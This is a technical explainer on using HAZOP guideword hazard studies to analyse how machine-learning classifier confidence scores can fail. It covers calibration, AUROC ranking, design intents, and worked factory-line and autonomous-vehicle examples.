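# Using hazard-study guidewords to find how a machine-learning confidence score can fail

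## What a confidence score says and how a guideword study works

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an object on the road "pedestrian" or "cyclist", or a scan "tumour" or "no tumour". Most machine-learning classifiers also output a number, usually between 0 and 1, to indicate how likely the answer is to be correct. This number is the confidence signal, and the component or person that uses it to make a decision is its consumer. The consumer typically applies a threshold. For instance, a car might act on the output if the confidence is above 0.9. If the confidence is lower, the case goes to a person or to a fallback such as slowing down, which engineers call deferral.

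The scheme depends on the confidence score behaving as the designers assumed. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from chemical engineering, a team looks for ways a quantity such as the flow in a pipe could depart from what its designers assumed. The team combines the quantity with short prompts called guidewords, such as No, More or Reverse, and works out the possible causes and consequences of each departure. To do the same for confidence, a team first needs to know what kind of quantity it is.

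### From raw outputs to a score

A neural-network classifier computes one raw number, a logit, for each class. Logits can be negative or far larger than 1, and they do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$. Suppose the logits are 4 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 1 for traffic sign. Softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier answers "pedestrian", and the usual practice, as in Zhu, Cheng and colleagues' *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), is to take the largest value, 0.84, as the confidence.

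Doubling every logit, to 8, 4 and 2, raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 but leaves the answer as "pedestrian". Doubling the logits on every other input would leave those answers unchanged too, so the accuracy would stay the same. The formula does not tie the size of the logits to how often the network is right.

Only training could supply that tie, and ordinary training does it poorly. Each training example has a one-hot label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all the others. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) explains that with such labels, the training loss (the number that training reduces) is minus the logarithm of the probability on the labelled class. In the example, the doubling cuts the loss by almost nine-tenths, from 0.17 to 0.02, although the network has learned nothing new about pedestrians.

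Training keeps raising the correct logit even after the model's answer is right. *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* (2025) derives the gradient on each logit, which is proportional to the predicted probability minus the label. For the pedestrian logit that is 0.84 − 1 = −0.16, so the next training step raises it further. The difference is zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which softmax cannot produce from finite logits. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) makes the same point in terms of the margin, the gap between the right logit and the rest: this loss, called cross-entropy, reaches its lowest value only at an infinite margin.

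Cross-entropy does reward probabilities that match the label frequencies. If the same blurry image appeared a hundred times in the training data, seventy times with the label "cyclist", the network would get the lowest loss by assigning that label a probability of 0.7. But most training images appear once, with one label, and a large network can fit nearly all of them. The logits then keep growing on examples that the network already gets right, and the network also produces large logits on new inputs, where it does make mistakes.

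Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) found in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that, after a network has memorised its training data, the limit on this growth comes from a balance between weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and epsilon, a small constant in the widely used Adam optimizer. Neither setting measures how often the network is wrong on new inputs. The network is usually overconfident as a result, but not always. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Minderer and colleagues in which recent non-convolutional image models were well calibrated.

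A confidence score also depends on the number of classes. *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* shows by simulation that, for random logits, the largest softmax value shrinks as classes are added. This value can never be lower than one divided by the number of classes, so a two-class model cannot report a confidence below 0.5, whatever the input. A threshold may therefore mean something different when copied to a model with a different number of classes.

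Confidence scores can also come from sources other than softmax. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained models, so disagreement among them lowers the score. An external wrapper adds a separate scorer to an unchanged classifier. One such scorer is ConfidNet, a network trained to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class. A language model can include a confidence score in its answer, as part of the text it generates. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared the plain softmax maximum on image classifiers with ConfidNet, Monte Carlo dropout (which repeats the prediction, here 50 times, with random parts of the network switched off) and several other methods. None of these methods beat the softmax maximum across the whole range of failure sources tested.

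### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the observed share of correct outputs. Formally, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Of all the outputs with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right. Calibration can be checked only across a group of outputs, because a single output is either right or wrong.

The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE), which Naeini and colleagues proposed in 2015. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes the standard method, which sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs.

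$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, 100 outputs could be split into two bins at a confidence of 0.75. The lower bin has 40 outputs with an average confidence of 0.60, and 26 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The upper bin has 60 outputs with an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.80. Weighting each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the outputs gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11.

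Because the ECE uses absolute values, a figure of 0.11 doesn't show whether the model is underconfident or overconfident. Here it is slightly underconfident at the low end and considerably overconfident at the high end, where the system acts without human review. The ECE also depends on the bins, which are chosen by whoever runs the test. With all 100 outputs in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE drops to 0.07 even though no output has changed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes how errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scored probability forecasts by language models, used ten bins.

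The ECE can also hide rare but serious errors, because a wildly wrong prediction may barely change the total. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that this could matter a great deal in a model that predicts whether a patient has a disease. For risk-averse uses, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests looking at the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 in the example. This measure is noisier, since a bin with five outputs can show a large gap by chance. For a guideword study, the most useful record is probably the signed gap in each bin, with the number of outputs beside it, because More and Less are different deviations and a single ECE figure does not distinguish them.

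### Ranking

Ranking is how well confidence scores place correct outputs above wrong ones, regardless of the actual values. The standard measure is failure-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Jaeger and colleagues compute it by varying the threshold across all confidence values and plotting the share of correct outputs the system keeps against the share of wrong outputs it keeps. The area under that curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means the ranking is uninformative, and anything below 0.5 means wrong outputs tend to score higher than correct ones.

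You can count the pairs in a small sample by hand. Say three correct outputs have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.6. That makes six pairs. The correct outputs at 0.9 and 0.8 are each higher than both wrong ones, which gives 4. The correct output at 0.6 is lower than the wrong one at 0.7 and ties with the one at 0.6, which adds 0.5. The total is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75.

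A confidence score can be well calibrated without ranking correct outputs above wrong ones, or the reverse. A classifier that gets eight out of ten inputs right and reports a confidence of 0.8 on every one is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold will either accept all ten outputs or defer all ten. Another classifier also gets eight out of ten right, but reports 0.99 on the correct outputs and 0.97 on the wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.98 catches both errors. However, it is poorly calibrated, because the outputs at 0.97 are never right. With a separate bin for each value, its ECE is 0.20. An engineer who assumed that 0.9 was a safe threshold would let both errors through.

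Jaeger and colleagues argue that a consumer that just applies a cut-off to the score needs only ranking. The engineer can set the cut-off on a validation set (labelled data held back for this purpose) by a practical rule such as "defer 20% of cases" or "let at most 5% errors remain", and never has to interpret the number. Jaeger and colleagues also ask what guarantee a practitioner could derive from an ECE of 0.11. Their argument is sound if new data resemble the validation set, but in their own experiment the risk guarantee began to fail once they corrupted the images. The argument also doesn't cover a person who reads "0.97" on a screen and takes it at face value, because that person needs the score to be calibrated.

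Improving one property can damage the other in real models too. Zhu and colleagues tested label smoothing, a training method that replaces the one-hot label with a blend of that label and equal shares for all classes. Earlier work had found it good for calibration. With a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, label smoothing lowered AUROC from 0.908 to 0.819. They conclude that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting failures. But in their own table, at the threshold that keeps 95% of correct outputs, about 45% of the wrong ones got through with or without label smoothing. AUROC averages over all thresholds and a deployed system uses one, so a study should also look at the threshold in use.

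AUROC also does not reflect how often the classifier is wrong. A confidence method that alters training can add errors that are easy to spot, which raises its AUROC but makes the system worse. Jaeger and colleagues therefore prefer to compare methods by the error rate among the outputs the system keeps, averaged over all thresholds.

### How a guideword study works

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British chemical company, developed HAZOP in the early 1960s. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guidance page from the UK Ministry of Defence, the company had examined its divisions' review techniques and concluded that their quality depended too heavily on who took part. After the Flixborough disaster of 1974, in which 28 people died at an English chemical plant, the wider chemical industry adopted the method, followed by the petroleum, food and water industries. The international standard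 is now *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

The team first divides the system into parts small enough for someone to define each one's purpose. A part can be a piece of equipment, a step in a procedure or, in a control system, an individual signal, which is why the method can be applied to a confidence score. In ASEMS Online's example of a tanker refuelling a ship at sea, the part is the line from the tanker to the ship's connection pipe, including the pump, a filter, the manual valves and the hose.

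Next the team writes down the design intent, which IEC defines as the "designer's desired, or specified range of behaviour" for the part. For the fuel line, the intent is to move fuel from the tanker to the ship's tank with the installed pump, at 500 litres per minute and no more than 3 bar above atmospheric pressure. The team then picks a parameter (IEC calls it a "property"), such as flow, and applies the guidewords to it one at a time.

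| Guideword | Meaning | Example in a process plant |
|---|---|---|
| No | Complete negation of the intent | No forward flow |
| More | Quantitative increase | Higher flow, temperature or pressure |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Lower flow, temperature or pressure |
| As well as | The intent, plus something extra | Impurities in the product |
| Part of | Only some of the intent | One component missing from a mixture |
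| Reverse | Logical opposite of the intent | Backflow; acid injected in place of alkali |
| Other than | Complete substitution | A different reaction; corrosion |
| Early, Late | Wrong by the clock | A valve opens ten minutes late |
| Before, After | Wrong place in a sequence | Heating starts before filling |

The first seven guidewords are the basic set, and IEC lists those about time and sequence separately. The table in the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) labels *As well as* and *Part of* "quantitative", which would make them duplicates of *More* and *Less*. IEC labels them "qualitative", which is correct. A team may add its own guidewords, but only before the examination begins.

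A guideword and a parameter together make a deviation: No plus flow gives "no flow". Some pairs are meaningless, and Primatech's *Understanding HAZOP Deviations*, a consultancy's technical note, offers "no temperature" as an example. The study leader usually strikes these out in advance. For each deviation that remains, the team asks what could cause it, what the consequences would be, which safeguards already exist and whether anyone needs to do more. This is the "no flow" entry for the fuel line, slightly shortened:

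| Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve on pump inlet closed | No transfer; pump runs dry, with possible damage, leakage to sea and fire | Operator's training; local stop button | Automatic cut-out for low level or dry running |
| Valve on pump outlet closed | No transfer; pump runs against a closed line, may overheat and leak | As above; valve normally open | Checklist of valve positions for every stage of delivery |
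| Line or filter blocked | As for the closed outlet valve | As above; the fuel is clean, so blockage is unlikely | None |

The deviation here has three causes, which need different remedies. For example, a cut-out for dry running does not protect against a closed outlet valve. It is normal for a row to end without a recommendation, but the team should still record the safeguards. The New South Wales Department of Planning explains that somebody may otherwise remove them later without knowing what they were for.

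The rest of the sheet doesn't mention overfilling the ship's tank. The tanker's storage tank holds 50 cubic metres and the ship's tank holds 20. At 500 litres per minute, an empty ship's tank is full after 40 minutes, and the crew measures the level by hand and stops the pump with a button. But the only cause listed under "more flow" is a burst hose or pipe. Overfilling may belong to a separate part, the tank itself, which this simple example leaves out. A guideword's usefulness also depends on the parameter it is applied to. Primatech notes that flow can mean either a rate or a quantity. A team that thought of flow only as a rate would miss overfilling, which it would find by applying More to the quantity.

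Beginners tend to mix up the cause, deviation and consequence columns. In Primatech's example, applying the guideword Reverse to the maintenance step "replace the check valve" gives the deviation "valve installed backwards". A novice might instead write the cause, "improper maintenance", or the effect on flow. The same mistake is easy to make with a classifier, where memorised training data is a cause, confidence above accuracy is a deviation, and a car that fails to brake is a consequence.

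The study team also needs to check whether the fault that a safeguard protects against would disable the safeguard too. In the worked example from the New South Wales Department of Planning, a distillation column can flood because its level controller fails. The team recommends a high-level alarm that is independent of that controller, because an alarm that relied on the failed instrument would not sound.

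The same guideline suggests a team of five to eight people, with an experienced chair from outside the organisation that runs the plant, and sessions of no more than half a day because the work is tedious. The team should use the meeting to find problems and leave difficult solutions for later. According to ASEMS Online, the method takes a lot of labour, depends on the leader and the team's knowledge, and concentrates on single failures, so combinations of events may need another technique such as fault tree analysis.

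The study also depends on the design intent being right, but IEC places verification of the intent outside the scope of a HAZOP and asks only that the leader make sure it is accurate enough to proceed. IEC adds that most documented intents cover little beyond basic functions under normal operating conditions. The fuel line's intent still provides a flow rate and a maximum pressure to compare against. A confidence score often comes with no such figures, so somebody has to write them before the guidewords are of any use.

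## Stating what the confidence signal should do and choosing the guidewords

A design intent is easier to write for a particular system than for confidence scores in general. In an invented example, a camera on a factory line photographs each part, and a classifier labels it "sound" or "defective". The classifier makes 10,000 decisions a day and sends a confidence score with each one. The line acts on the label when the score is above a threshold of 0.95 and sends the part to a human reviewer when the score is below it.

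| Confidence | Decisions | Correct | Wrong | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9,000 | 8,910 | 90 | Line acts on the label |
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | Reviewer decides |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,610 | 390 | |

The example uses only two scores to keep the arithmetic short, though a real classifier would produce a spread. The reviewers can handle 1,200 parts a day, 200 more than they currently get. The example also assumes they catch every error they see, though real reviewers miss some.

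The score is perfectly calibrated, so 99% of the outputs scored 0.99 are right, as are 70% of those scored 0.70. The line still acts on 90 wrong labels a day. Those errors are not a fault in the score, because one in a hundred outputs scored 0.99 is expected to be wrong.

The reviewers catch the other 300 of the 390 errors, or 77%. This figure is the diagnostic coverage, a term from the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 for the share of faults that a safety mechanism detects.

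The failure-detection AUROC takes more counting. Pairing each of the 9,610 correct outputs with each of the 390 wrong ones gives 3,747,900 pairs. The correct output has the higher score in 8,910 × 300 = 2,673,000 of them. Another 8,910 × 90 + 700 × 300 = 1,011,900 pairs are ties, which count as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{2{,}673{,}000 + 505{,}950}{3{,}747{,}900} \approx 0.85$$

### Writing the design intent

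A team cannot test a requirement such as "The confidence score shall be reliable". In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) divide each measurable requirement into three parts: the data it applies to, a measure of quality, and a pass/fail limit. The stated intent for a confidence signal should cover at least the event, the population, calibration, ranking, age and availability.

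The event is the outcome whose probability the score is supposed to give. On the factory line, "the label is correct" could mean that the label matches a reviewer's opinion of the photograph or that it matches a bench test of the part. The two will differ when a crack is too fine for the camera. The intent must also state the unit the score applies to. As Sicking and colleagues note, an image model may label every pixel while the system needs a confidence for each object or for the whole image.

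An object detector assigns confidence scores only to the objects it finds, so a pedestrian it misses has no score, and no threshold on the existing scores can catch that error. Sicking and colleagues suggest requiring high uncertainty in the areas of an image that contain undetected objects. Whether an area contains an undetected object is a different question from whether a label is correct, so it needs a separate signal.

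The population is the set of inputs on which the score should work. Sicking and colleagues argue that it is often wider than the set in the classifier's own specification, because the score should still give a warning on inputs the classifier was not designed to handle. They recommend describing the population in two ways and comparing the results. One is to set boundaries on meaningful features such as lighting or traffic. The other is to collect examples that are clearly inside the population, clearly outside it or on the border.

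The population also matters because a good average can hide a subgroup with many errors. Suppose 500 of the 9,000 parts scored at 0.99 come from the night shift and contain 50 of the 90 errors. The whole group is still 99% right, matching its score, but on the night shift one accepted label in ten is wrong. The design intent should therefore set separate limits for subgroups where errors are more likely or more harmful.

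A calibration tolerance needs to specify whether it allows overconfidence, underconfidence or both. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) define certainty as a lower bound on the probability of being correct. Under that definition, outputs scored at 0.95 that are right 99% of the time meet the intent, although an ordinary calibration test would mark them as underconfident. Sicking and colleagues likewise accept some extra caution in a score that triggers actions, but want a score used only for monitoring to be unbiased on average.

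Somebody also has to be able to check the tolerance. The factory learns the true answer for every part its reviewers see, but not for the 9,000 it accepts. If the reviewers used their 200 spare places to check accepted parts, they would expect to find two errors a day. After 50 days and 10,000 parts, they would expect 100 errors at an error rate of 1%, or 130 at 1.3%. Chance typically moves such a count by about 10, so they could tell those rates apart fairly well after 50 days, but not after a week.

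For ranking, the intent can include a minimum AUROC. It should also include the diagnostic coverage at the threshold in use and the number of cases the reviewers can handle, because coverage alone can easily be improved by deferring every case.

Age needs two limits because a score can be out of date in two ways. The message may be old. Sicking and colleagues mention that a confidence estimator may run at a different frame rate from the model it serves, in which case the latest score may belong to an earlier image. The calibration behind the score may also be old, even when the message arrives without delay.

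Availability is the share of outputs that arrive with a valid score. The intent should also say what the consumer does without one. For the factory line, with invented limits, the whole statement might look like this:

| Item | Design intent |
|---|---|
| Event | The label matches a bench test of the same part |
| Population | All parts of the current model, on both shifts, including images from a dirty lens |
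| Calibration | At 0.99, no more than 1.3% errors overall and 3% on the night shift; at 0.70, between 65% and 75% correct |
| Ranking | AUROC of at least 0.80; at the 0.95 threshold, coverage of at least 75% with no more than 1,200 deferrals a day |
| Age | The score reaches the gate within 200 milliseconds and carries the part's number; the last calibration check is under three months old |
| Availability | A valid score for 99.9% of parts; a part without one goes to a reviewer |

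### Four consumers with different needs

Most of these limits depend on how the consumer uses the score. The factory's consumer is a threshold gate, and Jaeger and colleagues argue that ranking is enough in this case. The gate needs calibration only if somebody chose the threshold by treating the score as a probability, for example by setting it at 0.95 because the factory can tolerate 5% errors.

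Sensor fusion uses the size of each confidence score to combine several sources into one estimate. Suppose a camera reports "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.9 and a radar reports "no pedestrian" with 0.8. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds multiply. The camera gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a pedestrian and the radar gives 1 to 4, so the combined odds are 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69.

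If the camera is right only 70% of the time when it reports 0.9, the correct odds are 0.58 to 1, a probability of 0.37, and the fused answer should have been "no pedestrian". Even so, the camera's scores could still rank its outputs very well. Fusion needs calibrated scores from every source, and those scores must describe the same object at the same moment.

A confidence score shown to a person needs to be calibrated for the kind of case they are looking at, because they may read it as the probability that the output is correct. Ranking cases by score helps the person decide which to check first, but they can't use the ranking alone to estimate how many errors to expect.

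A fallback trigger changes what the whole system does, for example by slowing a car down or handing control to a remote operator. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a simple form in which the system overrides an input with a safe value when its uncertainty passes a limit. In unfamiliar conditions, the trigger must receive low scores in time to act. It also needs a rule for when no score arrives, since the fault that makes a fallback necessary may also block the score.

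A company that sells a classifier may not know which of these consumers its customers will build. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe the same difficulty with an electric motor that could drive one wheel or a whole axle. In their experience, analysing the motor for every possible arrangement is more complex than analysing it in a specific vehicle. A supplier of confidence scores can publish calibration and ranking results, but only the customer can judge whether those results are good enough.

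### Whether the number itself needs validating

Engineers disagree about how much of this a safety study has to check. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, argue that safety needs a threshold that detects faults, but the score's value does not have to be meaningful. They use the system's safety requirements to determine what counts as a fault. "False negative" is too coarse a category, because mistaking a pedestrian for a car has different consequences from mistaking a car for a pedestrian, and it would be more useful to list the two separately. Each fault has either happened or not, so a continuous score is only a tool for deciding which.

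Aravantinos and Schlicht also doubt that anyone can validate the number directly. If two classifiers both recognise a pedestrian but report different uncertainties, no reference value exists to show which is better. A statistician would normally repeat an experiment to estimate a probability, but a neural network returns the same answer every time for the same input. Methods that get around this by sampling variants of the network still rely on the network's own outputs. They would instead set a threshold for each fault, run the system on a test set, and count how many faults it detected and how many it missed.

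The factory example shows how well this suits a fixed gate. If every 0.99 became 0.96 and every 0.70 became 0.10, calibration would be very poor. But coverage would still be 77%, and the gate would send the same 1,000 parts to the reviewers, who would catch the same 300 errors.

Diagnostic coverage, however, does not measure how many errors go undetected. In the original example, the line accepts 90 wrong labels a day, or 0.9% of all decisions. If the classifier deteriorates and makes three times as many errors in both groups, the reviewers catch 900 a day and the line accepts 270, but coverage is still 77%. A team therefore needs the number of undetected errors as well as the share detected.

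The main objection is that many consumers use the values between "fault" and "no fault". Groß and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that keeps a safe distance from the one in front. The safe distance depends on how hard the leading vehicle can brake, which depends on the friction between its tyres and the road. If the model's friction estimate is too low, the following vehicle underestimates how hard the leader can brake and drives too close. At 25 metres per second, if tyre grip limits braking, estimating friction at 0.6 when it is 0.9 makes the gap about 18 metres too short.

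The simplest design that Groß and colleagues consider replaces the estimate with the highest plausible friction whenever the uncertainty is above a fixed limit. Aravantinos and Schlicht could validate that design by counting. Another design changes the limit with the situation, because a collision at very low speed does less harm. A third receives an uncertainty for every possible friction value and chooses a value that is acceptably unlikely to be too low. In this design the score determines the distance directly, so an error anywhere on the scale can change what the vehicle does.

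Weighing risks in the factory raises the same problem. Suppose acting on a wrong label costs $C$ times as much as a review. Acting is cheaper on average when

$$(1-p)\,C < 1, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{1}{C}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the label is right. For a part where $C$ is 50, the line should act above 0.98. For a brake component where $C$ is 200, it should act only above 0.995. A label with a confidence of 0.99 is acceptable for the first part and not for the second. But if outputs at 0.99 are really right 97% of the time, the line should send both to a reviewer, and the coverage at a threshold of 0.95 would not reveal that.

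Aravantinos and Schlicht could answer that the team should measure the errors at every threshold it uses. That works for a few fixed thresholds but becomes impractical when the threshold varies continuously or another component combines the score with other scores. They open their paper by saying that probabilities are essential for data fusion, and they leave the use of uncertainty to resolve conflicts between components for later work. Sicking and colleagues, including Schlicht, later treated calibration and usefulness for a particular task as separate requirements. Counting detected and undetected errors is enough for a fixed threshold, but fusion, displays and risk-weighted choices also need calibration.

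### Guidewords for perception and machine learning

Once the team has written the intent, it can choose the guidewords. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted the classical list to systems that use cameras and machine learning to recognise their surroundings. They had considered a simplified version of HAZOP for computer systems, but it assumed simple data such as single numbers, and images are much richer. They went back to the original words and gave them new meanings:

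| Guideword | Reading for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Misses a relevant element | Pedestrians partly hidden by trees |
| More | Finds several elements too many | Joints in concrete taken for taxiway lines |
| Less | Finds several elements too few | Several people missing from a group |
| As well as | Finds an element that isn't there | A cloud formation taken for a truck |
| Part of | Misses an element that is there | One pedestrian hidden behind another |
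| Other than | Gives the wrong class | The moon taken for an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Gives a value the wrong sign | A pedestrian seems to approach but is walking away |
| Early | Identifies an object sooner than necessary | A needless reaction to a distant object |
| Late | Identifies an object too late for safe behaviour | A cyclist recognised when braking can no longer help |
| Intermittent | Finds and loses an element, or keeps changing its class | An object that switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" |

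Molloy and McDermid dropped the guidewords Before and After because they were interested in what the system perceives, not in what order. They admit that several of the remaining guidewords overlap and might eventually reduce to "false positive" and "false negative". They also stress that a deviation is not always dangerous. For example, the cloud that looked like a truck would probably have disappeared from the display as the car drove on.

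Molloy and McDermid added the guideword Intermittent themselves, and they illustrate it with a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. They also use the crash as an example of Late, but they wrongly state that the system identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigated the crash, the label at 1.2 seconds was "bicycle", and the agency's case page confirms that the system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian.

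According to the vehicle's records, the system changed its label for Herzberg repeatedly before impact. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her "vehicle". The label became "other" at 5.2 seconds and "vehicle" again at 4.2, then switched between the two several times. It became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "other" at 1.5, and "bicycle" again at 1.2. At that point the system first predicted that she would be fully in the car's path, but it could no longer carry out its plan to steer around her.

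The changing labels did so much damage because each time the label changed, the software that predicted the object's path ignored its earlier positions and often treated the object as stationary. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a check for broken components would have found nothing. The NTSB's timeline lists labels and predicted paths but no confidence scores, so we can't tell from it whether a low score would have given a warning.

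The HILLS method covers more of how engineers build the model. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, tried it on an underwater vehicle that finds its own dock. They examined the whole vehicle, then the steps of developing the model, such as collecting and labelling data, and finally the inside of the network. They added five guidewords for the last two. Wrong means that a setting or value is incorrect. Invalid means that data isn't valid and may conflict with another component. Incomplete means that part of a value is missing. Perturbed means that an outside attacker has altered the data, and Incapable means that nobody can label part of the data.

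The HILLS words are less useful as deviations of a confidence score. "Wrong confidence" doesn't distinguish a score that is too high from one that is too low, which the team needs to know first. An invalid score, such as 1.7, fits under No, because the consumer has no usable number. Incomplete is close to Part of. Perturbed and Incapable describe causes, such as an attacker raising the score on a wrong label, or calibration data missing the parts that nobody could label. The HILLS words are most useful as prompts when the team fills in the cause column.

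Qi and colleagues concede that choosing guidewords is quite subjective and that two experts may use different words for the same cause. A team should therefore agree on written definitions before the first session.

### Reading the guidewords for confidence

Neither Molloy and McDermid nor Qi and colleagues apply guidewords to the confidence score. The readings below adapt the method to the score and are not an established standard. The simplified version of HAZOP that Molloy and McDermid rejected would miss problems with calibration and ranking, because these are properties of many scores together and it would check only whether a single score is present and within range.

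| Guideword | Reading for confidence | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| More | Confidence is higher than accuracy | Average confidence and the observed share correct, in each range of scores |
| Less | Confidence is lower than accuracy | The same two figures |
| Reverse | Wrong outputs tend to score higher than correct ones | Failure-detection AUROC with 0.5, overall and in important subgroups |
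| Late | The score or its calibration is older than the intent allows | The age of each with its limit |
| No | The score is missing, constant or unrelated to correctness | The share of valid scores with its limit; the spread of scores; AUROC with 0.5 |

More and Less are the easiest guidewords to misread. In a pipe, "more flow" means more than a fixed figure, such as 500 litres per minute. The right confidence score depends instead on how often the outputs are correct. The factory's 0.99 is high but not a case of More, because 99% of the outputs with that score are right. A score of 0.60 would be a case of More if only 40% of the outputs with that score were right.

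One bad decision can't establish either deviation, even if the model was 99% confident and the decision led to an accident, because calibration can be checked only across a group of outputs. The factory's classifier is 99% confident and wrong 90 times a day while meeting its design intent.

The same set of scores can also show More at the top of the range and Less at the bottom, as in the earlier ECE example. The team should record these separately, because More lets extra errors through the gate and Less gives the reviewers unnecessary work.

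The guideword "other than" is worth a row when a score could refer to the wrong event. For example, an object detector might report how likely it is that a box contains any object. If the consumer takes this as the probability that the label "pedestrian" is correct, the score may be misleading even if it is accurate. The remedy is to correct the interface, because adjusting the calibration would only hide the confusion.

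The guideword "part of" applies when the score covers only part of the event. A detector may give 98% confidence that an object is a cyclist, but that score doesn't cover the cyclist's position. A consumer deciding whether there is room to overtake needs to know the confidence in both. This row would be empty for the factory's sound-or-defective label, so the team could strike it out in advance.

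The guideword "intermittent" matters when a consumer looks at a run of scores. Suppose the factory line stops automatically after five scores below 0.95 in a row, and a flickering lamp repeatedly produces three low scores followed by a high one. The line never stops, even though three-quarters of the scores are below the threshold.

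## More: confidence higher than accuracy

Suppose the factory's classifier starts to mislabel 5% of the parts it scores at 0.99, up from 1%. It still scores 9,000 parts a day at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.70.

| | As intended | With 5% errors at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels the line acts on | 90 | 450 |
| Wrong labels the reviewers catch | 300 | 300 |
| Diagnostic coverage | 300/390 = 77% | 300/750 = 40% |
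| Average confidence | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy | 96.1% | 92.5% |
| Failure-detection AUROC | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The reviewers would not notice, because they would still receive 1,000 parts a day and find 300 errors. An alarm on the average confidence would not go off either. All 360 extra errors are in parts that nobody looks at, so the factory can find them only by comparing accepted labels with the correct ones.

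### Effects on each consumer

If the gate also weighs the cost of errors, it will act on some parts that it should send to a reviewer, such as the earlier part where a wrong label cost 50 times as much as a review.

In sensor fusion, an overconfident camera can override a correct radar, as in the earlier example. Fusion can also produce an overconfident score from individually calibrated ones. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways to combine the uncertainties of successive images of one traffic sign. The simplest is to multiply them. If two images each have a 5% chance of a wrong label, the product is 0.25%. But if mud on the sign causes both errors, the second image adds almost no information, and the real figure is still close to 5%. Taking the lowest uncertainty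 in the series tends to select whichever estimate is too low. Taking the highest is safer, but it can overstate the uncertainty so much that fusing the images has little benefit.

A person who sees 0.99 on a screen has less reason to check the label. They would expect two errors in 200 parts, but there would be ten if the accuracy were 95%. How much less they check probably depends on their workload and past experience with the system, so a team should measure it in the workplace.

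A fallback starts only when the confidence score is low. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, give the examples of a car that relies more on its other sensors and a diagnosis that passes to a doctor. If the model is overconfident on an unfamiliar input, neither fallback starts. Testing the fallback separately would not reveal the problem, because the fallback may work correctly once started.

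### Why confidence exceeds accuracy

Training on one-hot labels keeps enlarging the logits after the network has fitted its training data, but the harm shows up only on new data. In the earlier example, doubling the logits reduced the loss by 0.15 when "pedestrian" was correct. If the object is a cyclist, the same doubling raises the loss from 2.17 to 4.02. On new images with these logits, doubling lowers the average loss only if fewer than about 7.5% of the answers are wrong.

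Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed overconfidence in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error rate fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose, so the network was labelling slightly more images correctly but its probabilities were getting worse. Calibration error also grew as they made networks deeper or wider or reduced weight decay, although they do not claim to have proved the cause.

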